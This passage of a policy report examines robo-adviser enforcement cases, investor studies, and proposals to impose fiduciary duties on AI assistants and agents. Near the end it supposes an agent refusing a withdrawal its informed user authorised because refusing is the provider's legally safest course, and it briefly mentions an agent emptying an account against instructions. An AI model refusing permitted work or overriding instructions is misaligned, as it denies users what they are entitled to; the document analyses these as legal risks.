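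Holding a large share of an account in cash could greatly reduce a long-term saver's returns. If 29.4% of an account earned 1% a year in cash and the rest earned 5%, the whole account would grow at about 3.8% a year. After 27 years, $20,000 would become about $55,100, instead of $74,700 if it had all earned 5%. The same portfolio might have suited someone who planned to spend the money within a year. The SEC objected to how Schwab had chosen the amount of cash and to what it had told clients.

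Its case against Wealthfront concerned a service that deliberately defers tax. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $8,000. The software sells it and buys a similar fund. The client can use the $2,000 loss to cancel out a gain elsewhere, which saves $300 if gains are taxed at 15%. But the new fund cost only $8,000, so if the client later sells it for $12,000, the taxable gain will be $4,000 instead of $2,000, and the client will owe the $300 then. Having the use of the money in the meantime usually makes this worthwhile, although someone who faces a higher tax rate later could lose money.

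The SEC (2018) penalized Wealthfront for failing to watch all its clients' accounts for wash sales as it had promised, but did not assess whether the exchange was good for those clients. A wash sale occurs when an investor sells an investment at a loss and buys substantially the same one within 30 days before or after the sale. US tax law then postpones the deduction for the loss. The SEC found that wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the service over more than three years. Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion at the time, paid a $250,000 penalty.

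On the same day, the SEC fined Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, $80,000 for advertising client returns calculated from less than 4% of its client accounts, which had done better than average. These were the SEC's first cases against robo-advisers.

Coding errors and undisclosed limits in Betterment's tax software cost clients about $4 million in possible tax benefits, according to the SEC (2023). The losses were spread over more than 25,000 accounts and averaged about $160 per account. Few clients would notice such a loss, and fewer would sue over it. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went to clients. The SEC also found that Betterment had breached its fiduciary duty by changing its advisory contract without advance notice. Lange makes a similar complaint about developers who change an assistant that people already rely on, though he would object even if they gave notice.

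### The withdrawn proposal and the position in 2026

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop firms from using such technology to benefit themselves at investors' expense. An obvious target would have been a trading app that learned which notifications made people trade more and earned money on every trade. Firms would have had to eliminate the conflict of interest or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. Many firms objected that the rule defined the technology broadly enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets.

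The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. It does not intend to issue a final version and would have to publish a new proposal if it later decided to adopt a rule, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

The existing duties still apply to registered firms that use AI. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) reports that the SEC and FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, both hold that a firm's obligations stay the same when it uses generative AI to advise ordinary investors. In October 2026, the SEC (2026) listed advisers' fiduciary obligations and conflicts of interest among its examiners' priorities for the coming year. The list also includes "super intelligence". Hunter's *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) explains that a September executive order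 directed federal agencies to use this term for AI.

The rules are less clear for AI tools whose developers are not registered advisers. In February 2026, Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, said that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI but "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He also asked whether a model that communicated with investors would itself need to register as an adviser, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*.

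Two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC in June to ask how its rules apply when customers let AI agents trade for them. They set a deadline of 31 July, but the SEC had apparently published no answer by mid-August. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), some brokerages disclose that they may not supervise or audit these agents or guarantee that the agents' output is suitable.

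### Which conflict each rule addresses

Most of this regulation concerns conflicts between the firm and its client. The table also shows where the regulation addresses conflicts between a client's present and future interests.

| Rule or case | Firm against client | Client's present against future |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff guidance, 2017 | Disclose fees, conflicts and the algorithm's limits | Point out inconsistent answers and choices |
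| SEC interpretation, 2019 | Eliminate or disclose conflicts | Consider the client's goals and time horizon |
| EU suitability rules | Recommend only suitable products | Ask about horizon, access to cash and affordable losses |
| Wealthfront, 2018 | False statement about a service | Not at issue |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Misleading advertising | Not at issue |
| Schwab, 2022 | Hidden profit from clients' cash | Not at issue |
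| Betterment, 2023 | Misstatements and unannounced contract changes | Not at issue |
| SEC proposal, 2023–2025 | Eliminate or neutralise conflicts in predictive software | Not at issue |

(Wealthfront and Betterment did not necessarily profit from their mistakes. Their cases belong with the others because the firms misinformed clients, and not because the clients wanted something that they would later regret.)

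None of these four enforcement cases tested what a robo-adviser owes a client who wants to act against her own later interests. Three sets of rules bear on this question, but only when the firm is deciding what to recommend. They require the firm to ask about the future and, at most, to warn a client whose choice doesn't fit. None sets a weight like λ or requires the firm to resist a withdrawal.

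Rules about firms' conflicts of interest can still greatly help a client's later self, because high charges accumulate for decades. Feng and colleagues cite a study of Canadian households whose advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust automatically as the investor ages. If the woman had $200,000 growing at 5% a year, an extra 1.5% in annual charges would leave her with about $506,300 at 67 instead of $746,700. The difference of about $240,000 is more than three times what the $20,000 withdrawal would cost her, so reviewing her fees might protect her old age better than arguing with her about the holiday.

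### What happened to people who used robo-advisers

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a portfolio tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in 2015. The tool recommended a better mix of shares based on what a client already owned, and the client could accept the trades together or ignore them. The brokerage's staff had telephoned clients to promote the tool, so the researchers compared clients who answered and adopted it with clients the staff had tried and failed to reach. A simple comparison with other clients would have been misleading because keen investors are more likely to try a new tool.

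The effects depended on how many stocks clients owned before using the tool. Those with fewer than five became better diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. For those with more than ten, the tool hardly changed diversification. They traded more, but their average performance did not improve. A brokerage that earns commission on trades could profit from the extra trading even if its clients did not.

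The tool also reduced, but did not eliminate, three common habits: selling winners too early while holding on to losers, buying whatever has recently risen, and paying too much attention to a portfolio's best and worst performers. These habits can sacrifice later returns for the satisfaction of taking a profit today. But they are mistakes about how to invest, and a client who stops making them may be just as likely as before to spend her pension early.

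In *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) examined Americans who had managed their own investments before joining a large service that combined software with human advisers. After joining, they held less cash and fewer individual shares, and more bonds, foreign investments and cheap index funds, which track a market. Their risk-adjusted returns improved. The people who gained most had little investment experience, held a lot of cash, traded often, or owned expensive actively managed funds.

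Those gains are plausible, and they went to people who needed help. But the investors chose when to join, perhaps when they had decided to take their finances more seriously. Because the service included human advisers, the results do not isolate the software's effect. Part of the improvement also came from moving into diversified, low-cost funds, which people can buy without a robo-adviser.

### Clients who ignore advice or sell in a downturn

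*Human–Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) examines alerts like those the SEC staff suggested. In French workplace savings plans, a robo-adviser proposed a portfolio and later alerted savers if their investments had drifted too far from it. The savers decided whether to act. After receiving alerts, they rebalanced in ways that kept them closer to their targets, and they earned higher returns. Here again, people had chosen to use the service. The alerts also reminded them of a plan they had already accepted, which is easier than persuading someone to give up a holiday.

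Abandoning a plan may do the most damage during a crash. Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2022) studied 653,455 American brokerage accounts belonging to 298,556 households in *When Do Investors Freak Out?*. They defined a panic sale as one in which the value of a household's shares fell by at least 90% within a month and trading caused at least half of the fall. Panic sales were rare but became much more common when markets dropped sharply. About 31% of the people who made them never returned to risky investments. These were ordinary brokerage accounts, so the study does not show whether robo-advised clients panic less often.

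People who rated their investment knowledge or experience as excellent were more likely to panic when markets fell. This supports ESMA's advice not to rely on self-ratings. A robo-adviser that gave confident clients the riskiest portfolios could be choosing the people most likely to sell when prices are lowest.

Capponi, Olafsson and Zariphopoulou (2022), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, consider how much weight an adviser should give to what clients say in a downturn. In their mathematical model, the client's attitude to risk changes over time, and the client reports it only when the software prompts them. Frequent prompts keep the information up to date but also make it reflect more of the client's passing moods.

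Suppose a crash frightens the woman, and her answers now imply an A of 5 instead of 3. If the firm's other estimates stay the same, software that applied the portfolio formula to her new answers alone would cut her shares from 51% of the account to 31%, selling after prices had fallen. Software that averaged her old and new answers would use an A of 4 and keep 39% in shares. Capponi and colleagues argue that clients do better if the adviser counteracts their tendency to reduce risk in a downturn. Their argument depends on the assumption that the rewards for taking risk are higher at those times.

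Averaging the answers means choosing how much weight to give what she says now and what she said earlier, as with λ in the holiday example. It is also hard to reconcile with the duty to keep a client's information up to date. If she lost her job in the same recession, she would have good reason to want less risk, and software that treated her new answers as panic would ignore a real change in her circumstances. A firm could ask her what has changed before it adjusts anything, and tell her if it plans to discount her new answers.

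### What fiduciary duty changed among human advisers

To find the effect of a fiduciary duty, researchers need to compare similar advisers under different rules. American brokers allow this comparison because courts in some states hold them to a fiduciary duty and courts in others do not. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared sales of deferred annuities on either side of state borders. Deferred annuities are insurance contracts that people buy as investments and can later turn into an income. As a further check, the researchers looked at registered investment advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty in every state.

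The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year. If the woman's $20,000 earned 5.25% instead of 5%, she would have about $5,000 more at 67. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence that the duty restrained bad advice directly, beyond any improvement that came from raising firms' costs and driving some out of business.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling expensive annuities, and sales responded several times as strongly to the brokers' financial interests as to the customers'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to impose a fiduciary standard on brokers who advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52%, and Egan and colleagues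 estimate that investors were better off overall. A court struck the rule down in 2018, before it had fully taken effect, so much of the change seems to have come from firms preparing for it.

Both studies support extending fiduciary duty to people who sell retirement products, and both concern the conflict between seller and customer. Extending it may well make customers richer in old age. But neither study examined whether advisers with a fiduciary duty were better at helping clients who were tempted to spend too soon.

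### Separating the software from the law

Studies of robo-advised clients examined the effects of using the software, while studies of regulated human advisers examined the effects of regulating people. Neither shows whether fiduciary regulation of software works.

| Study | Who gave the advice | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Acunto and colleagues | Software | Use of the tool | Better diversification for clients with few shares |
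| Rossi and Utkus | Software and humans | Joining the service | Less cash, cheaper funds, better risk-adjusted returns |
| Bianchi and Brière | Software | Use of the service and its alerts | Portfolios closer to target, higher returns |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Humans | Legal duty | Returns up by about 0.25 points a year |
| Egan and colleagues | Humans | Expected legal duty | Sales of expensive annuities down 52% |

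In the three studies of software, the legal rules were the same before and after people began to use it. The improvements therefore came from the service, or from the kind of people who joined, and might have been just as large without a fiduciary duty. In the two studies of annuities, the law changed, but the advisers were human. A human broker may steer customers towards whatever pays the broker best that month, whereas software does so only if someone at the company designed or trained it to, as Schwab's cash allocations illustrate. A duty could therefore affect software less than human brokers, because there is less everyday temptation to restrain, or more, because correcting a single rule changes the advice to every client.

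Without any change in the law, a robo-adviser could test the question that matters most to the woman, which is whether seeing the tax and the estimated cost at retirement makes clients less likely to withdraw money early. It could show these figures to a randomly chosen group of clients before they confirm an early withdrawal, then follow them and the remaining clients for several years. If 5% of clients who start to request an early withdrawal normally complete it, the company would need about 28,400 of these clients in each group to detect a fall to 4.5%.

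## Extending fiduciary duties from robo-advisers to general AI assistants

A robo-adviser could run that test because it does one job, so all the clients who start a withdrawal are doing much the same thing. In one week, the woman's agent might compare flights, explain her father's test results and check her pension. OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched features that let their chatbots analyse medical records, according to TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*. This range of tasks makes it harder to say what a fiduciary duty would require of an assistant.

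### What changes with a general assistant

A robo-adviser that manages an IRA gets its goal from the type of account, so it can only treat a holiday as a departure from the plan. A general assistant has no such preset goal. The woman has asked it to help with both the trip and the pension, and both are equally part of its job.

A general AI assistant also has no fixed questionnaire. Caspi, Felber and Gillis point out in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* that robo-advisers collect detailed information from identified clients and mostly follow clear rules that regulators can understand. Language models are opaque, and people often consult them without describing their circumstances. An agent with a long memory and access to bank accounts may now have far more information about a user than any form would collect, but only on subjects that have come up. For example,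 it could have processed 300 messages about a user's flights and still have no information about whether she has a second pension.

Developers train general assistants on people's approval, whereas a robo-adviser's portfolio formula does not change because clients enjoyed its last recommendation. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure a developer might use. Feedback that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction is an imperfect substitute, so relying on it is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the measure misleads and keeps it because correcting it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start. On this view, a company that trains on users' approval of cheerful replies about holidays is careless at first. It becomes disloyal if it learns that such replies leave out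 the tax and carries on for the sake of engagement.

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and Jillian Ross, a computer scientist there, compare language models with robo-advisers in a paper posted in November 2026. They propose a research programme to turn the duties of care and loyalty into standards for AI systems, including "compliance modules" and rules designed with regulators, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

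*Generative AI from Theory to Practice* (Lo and Ross, 2024) describes some of the difficulties of applying an adviser's fiduciary duties to a language model. An adviser with a duty of care must recognise when it lacks information, but a language model can deliver good and bad advice in the same pleasant, convincing tone. A client may notice a human adviser hesitating, but has no such clue with the model. An adviser must also be able to explain its recommendations, both to a retired client who never finished high school and to a regulator, but it is hard to trace which training data or which part of a large model's network produced an answer.

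Loyalty is difficult because a brokerage could instruct its model to favour products that earn commission, as *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) explains. Lo plans to train a model on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, which he calls "a fossil record" of the ways people have exploited clients. This record should help a model recognise a hidden commission, but it may contain much less about a client who has an honest adviser and wants to spend her own savings.

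Lo thinks it would be a mistake at present to let AI agents make financial decisions, partly because a model cannot be penalised as a human adviser can. Without penalties, he says, the duty to put clients first "has no teeth". The obvious solution is to penalise a company instead.

### Who would owe the duty

Greenwood (2026) finds in *Loyal Agent Evals* that AI companies generally do not accept a fiduciary role in their consumer terms and tend to leave users with the risk of relying on the output.

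Lange argues that the terms do not determine whether a fiduciary relationship exists. A person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, openly or by implication, to act in someone else's interest, if that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. Developers do this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user. Lange looks at what the system is for, how much personal information users are encouraged to share, and how long they are meant to use it. He thinks a general assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months, customised it and trusted it with personal details.

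The developer then owes that user four duties. In the retirement case they would work roughly as follows:

- **Loyalty:** the developer must not let its interest in keeping her subscription shape the agent's advice at her expense.
- **Care:** it must use competent, informed judgement, and find out about harms it could reasonably discover.
- **Good faith:** it must not change the agent for purposes she did not sign up for, as in the update meant to improve users' lives.
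- **Candour:** it must tell her the material facts about the service, including later changes to it.

In Lange's account, a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if nobody loses money. The assistant also has to be candid in the conversation itself, because a notice at sign-up is not enough. A company could warn the woman on her first day that its assistant tends to agree with people, but she would probably forget the warning or assume that today's conversation was an exception.

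In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks also considers how a company markets and designs a system and how people rely on it, but adds that the system's own conduct can create a fiduciary duty. Suppose a company's writing assistant tells a user that it will look after her retirement. If she relies on this, the company could owe her duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, even if it never planned to offer financial advice. The duties would cover only the role the assistant took on, and the company could not disclaim them in its standard terms. The duty is less clear if she assumes the assistant has an authority it never claimed.

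*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), proposes a narrower duty. It would bind both the company that trained the model and the company that runs the agent, but only when the agent acts with authority the user has delegated. The duty would cover an agent that could make the withdrawal but not a chatbot that only discussed it. The brief proposes starting with regulated fields such as finance and healthcare.

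They list four obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and stop it from steering users towards the companies' own products or partners to the users' detriment. Companies could use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's express consent for certain high-stakes actions.

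Marks thinks American courts can start extending fiduciary duties to AI assistants now, without a new law, because they have long decided whether new relationships are fiduciary by examining the facts. In the HAI brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose the duty, since agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and they want Congress to act. Marks's approach does not depend on agency law, but a company would not know whether it owed the duty until a court had ruled on a system like its own.

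### Khan and Pozen's objections

The idea has already failed once, with digital platforms. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating platforms as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen criticised the proposal in a 2019 article. Lange summarises their objections as structural conflict, the difficulty of enforcing the duties at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label would displace stronger measures.

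A fiduciary duty to users creates a structural conflict because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company makes money by holding people's attention, serving users loyally may mean earning less. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial firms already manage duties to both shareholders and patients or clients. The American annuity study partly supports their reply, since customers' returns were higher where brokers owed a fiduciary duty.

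Lange accepts that the conflict of interest is harder to manage in AI. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change one without the other. But a commercial assistant may be trained to maximise a measure of engagement. Under Lange's rule, a developer must eliminate a conflict if it can and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. A company that followed this rule might have to stop training its assistant on retention data. Directors would find that especially hard to justify to shareholders if the harm to users was decades away and the lost revenue would appear in the next quarter.

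The HAI brief largely agrees with the critics about enforcement. Users rarely see a breach, and each loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Such reports would reveal an agent that emptied an account against instructions, but perhaps not one that gave slightly poor advice for 20 years.

Khan and Pozen worry partly that a legislature that has made platforms promise loyalty may feel less need for stronger measures, such as restricting their advertising or breaking them up. Lange presents the duties he proposes as an addition to regulation and competition policy, and admits that developers might adopt the procedures while leaving the conflict of interest in place. Marks replies that the older proposal for platforms failed because they lacked features that fiduciary law requires: a defined purpose,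 real delegation by users, and vulnerability based on trust.

A general assistant doesn't obviously have a defined purpose either. Marks can answer that its purpose comes from whatever it undertakes to do for a particular user. In the woman's case that might be "manage my money", which is definite enough to rule out hidden commissions, but not definite enough to determine whether managing her money well means paying for the trip or protecting the pension.

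### Bills in Congress and the states

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner, describes a bill that would require AI agents "to act in the best interests of users". Agents' providers would have to register with the FTC, and large online platforms would have to open their services to agents that users have authorised. This access would make it easier for users to leave a disloyal agent for another, so the bill combines a fiduciary-style duty with the kind of competition measure that critics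 of information fiduciaries feared such a duty would displace.

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is more specific. An agent may not manage a user's accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, or conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of what it does. No contract or form of consent can waive these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine describes much the same duties in the bill as introduced and notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction.

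The duties in the draft bill apply to agents authorised to deal with platforms that have more than 50 million American customers, so withdrawals made through an agent used only with a small pension provider might not be covered.

Most other bills concern chatbots and children. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The group wants a duty of care that would make companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors.

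The GUARD Act, which would protect children from AI chatbots, has advanced further in Congress than Warner's agent bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026), and it was on the Senate's calendar by 11 May (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). A bill introduced in July would bar companies from offering minors features designed to foster emotional dependence or compulsive use (IANS, *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were reportedly working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

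The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced in 2026. Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines companion chatbots so broadly that it may cover many ordinary customer-service bots, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to shape such laws to exempt some of their main products.

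### What the proposals say about time

Several of these proposals deal with harm that arrives late or builds up slowly, though they go about it in different ways.

| Proposal | Who would owe the duty | Most relevant provision on time |
|---|---|---|
| Lange | Whoever controls the assistant's training, monitoring and updates | Look for harms that build up unnoticed by the user |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers of agents with delegated authority | Get consent before certain high-stakes actions |
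| Marks | The company that deploys the system | Do not exploit emotional reliance |
| AI AGENT Act | Agents and their providers | Do not cause reasonably foreseeable harm |
| July bill on addictive chatbots | Chatbot companies, for minors | Do not offer features designed to foster dependence |

Lange's duty of care goes furthest. Someone who reads their conversations one at a time may not notice becoming more isolated or deluded over several months, but the developer could see the pattern across many users. Lange holds that a developer that could detect such a pattern and doesn't look is in breach, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. This duty would apply if an agent's users gradually stopped saving, but it would leave open what the developer should do about a user who had thought about her pension and preferred to spend the money on a holiday.

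The HAI brief is mainly about companies that profit at users' expense. Under its consent rule, the agent would have to ask the woman before withdrawing the $20,000, and she would readily agree. The request would protect her later interests no better than asking "Are you sure?" unless it included the tax and what the withdrawal would cost her at 67.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, addresses the conflict more directly, arguing that a fiduciary assistant should put users' best interests ahead of engagement, even if that leaves them less satisfied in the short run. If a user asked about vaping, the assistant could explain the risks and still give the information. Erickson would decide which harms the assistant should prevent by considering how severe and likely they are, whether they are acute or chronic, and whether they affect other people, but he leaves open how to weigh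 these factors. A smaller pension is a chronic, fairly mild harm that mostly affects the woman herself, which suggests that the assistant should only warn her.

None of these proposals contains a duty to balance a user's present interests against later ones, but the AI AGENT Act could unintentionally settle the question. The 10% additional tax on an early withdrawal is foreseeable. If it counts as "harm", the agent may not make the withdrawal even if the woman authorises it, because consent does not waive the duty. Refusing might be the provider's safest course, since the relevant prohibitions restrict what an agent does with her accounts and barely address what it declines to do. Trust law, by contrast, gives effect to an informed beneficiary's consent. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that a cost an informed adult accepts for herself is not a harm under the Act.

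### What a duty to balance would need

A legislature could add a duty to give due regard to a user's present and future interests. To make the duty enforceable, the legislature would have to specify what companies must record and explain, who checks their work, and what a user can recover.

The U.S. Senate draft requires records of an agent's actions, which would show that the woman withdrew $20,000 on a certain day. A balancing duty would also have to require records of what the agent told her beforehand and how she answered. She should have her own copy in case the company no longer exists when she is 67.

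The agent's reasons are harder to record because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its answer. It would be more useful to record details a reviewer can check, such as the 5% growth rate, the 22% tax band, and whether the agent asked if the dates could move. If the agent had assumed 10% growth, the reviewer could see that it had exaggerated the cost of the trip.

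Reviewers could examine the agent's process, as courts do with trustees, without asking whether it struck the perfect balance. For example, a reviewer could give the agent the same request twice, once with instructions that the company earns commission on flights and once with instructions that it earns a fee on savings. If the warning were gentler in the first test than in the second, the company's interests would be affecting the advice. Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial ties to the developer, can inspect its training data and monitoring, and are free to publish what they find.

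The remedy is simplest when the agent withholds a fact. If it never mentioned the $6,400 in tax, the woman would learn of the loss when she filed her return and could claim soon afterwards. She would still have to show that she would have acted differently, just as Georgina Nestle had to prove that her trustee's failings caused a loss.

Existing remedies work poorly for harm that builds up slowly. Suppose poor advice led a user to save $100 less each month for 20 years. At 5% growth, she would end up about $40,600 short. The AI AGENT Act would treat violations as breaches of an FTC rule, and the FTC generally has three years from such a breach to sue for refunds or damages. If she discovered the problem only after the 20 years, a claim limited to the last three years of bad advice would cover about $3,900 of her loss. A balancing duty would therefore need a time limit that starts when the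 user could reasonably have discovered the harm.

It might also need insurance or a compensation fund, because a company can fail before its users reach old age. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing claims that its products had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

### The privacy cost of watching for slow harm

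To detect harm that develops slowly, a developer has to monitor users for months or years, which adds to its power over them, as Lange recognises. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many parts of someone's life can infer things that person never disclosed, including cognitive decline and financial distress. Those inferences could help a developer protect a user, but they could also help a lender identify when she is desperate for money.

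The proposals are in tension over monitoring users' conversations for harm. Lange would require developers to analyse conversations across their users for gradual changes as well as sudden failures. The HAI brief would require informed consent for any use of data beyond carrying out the user's instructions. The AI AGENT Act draft allows an agent to use data only as reasonably necessary for the services the user delegated, and it is unclear whether looking for gradual harm would qualify. If monitoring depends on consent, the people who refuse may include some of those most at risk, such as a user who already suspects that someone is watching him.

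The number of users a developer must observe depends on the harm. To detect a half-percentage-point change in early withdrawals, it would need roughly 30,000 users in each group, much as in the robo-adviser's test, and could observe only volunteers. But if a new version of the assistant doubled the rate of a rare crisis from one user in 10,000 to two, the developer would need about 235,000 users in each group to detect the change. Detecting the rarest and most serious harms would therefore require surveillance of the most users and of their most intimate conversations.

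A developer might respond by storing nothing and saying that it was protecting privacy. Lange would accept this if privacy was the real reason, but not if the developer chose the design to avoid learning what it had a duty to know. He would have developers document their decisions so that reviewers could tell the difference. Erickson suggests that some users may want conversations that disappear after a set time, but a woman who chose this would be deleting evidence she might need at 67.

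Some designs reduce the loss of privacy. A company could keep totals for groups of users and store the detailed record on the woman's device, encrypted so that only she could open it. From the totals, the company could see that many users had stopped saving, but not that she was one of them, so it would have to look at her account before it could help her individually. Her agent can warn her about the tax on this withdrawal without such monitoring, because it can calculate the tax from the account she has already given it access to.
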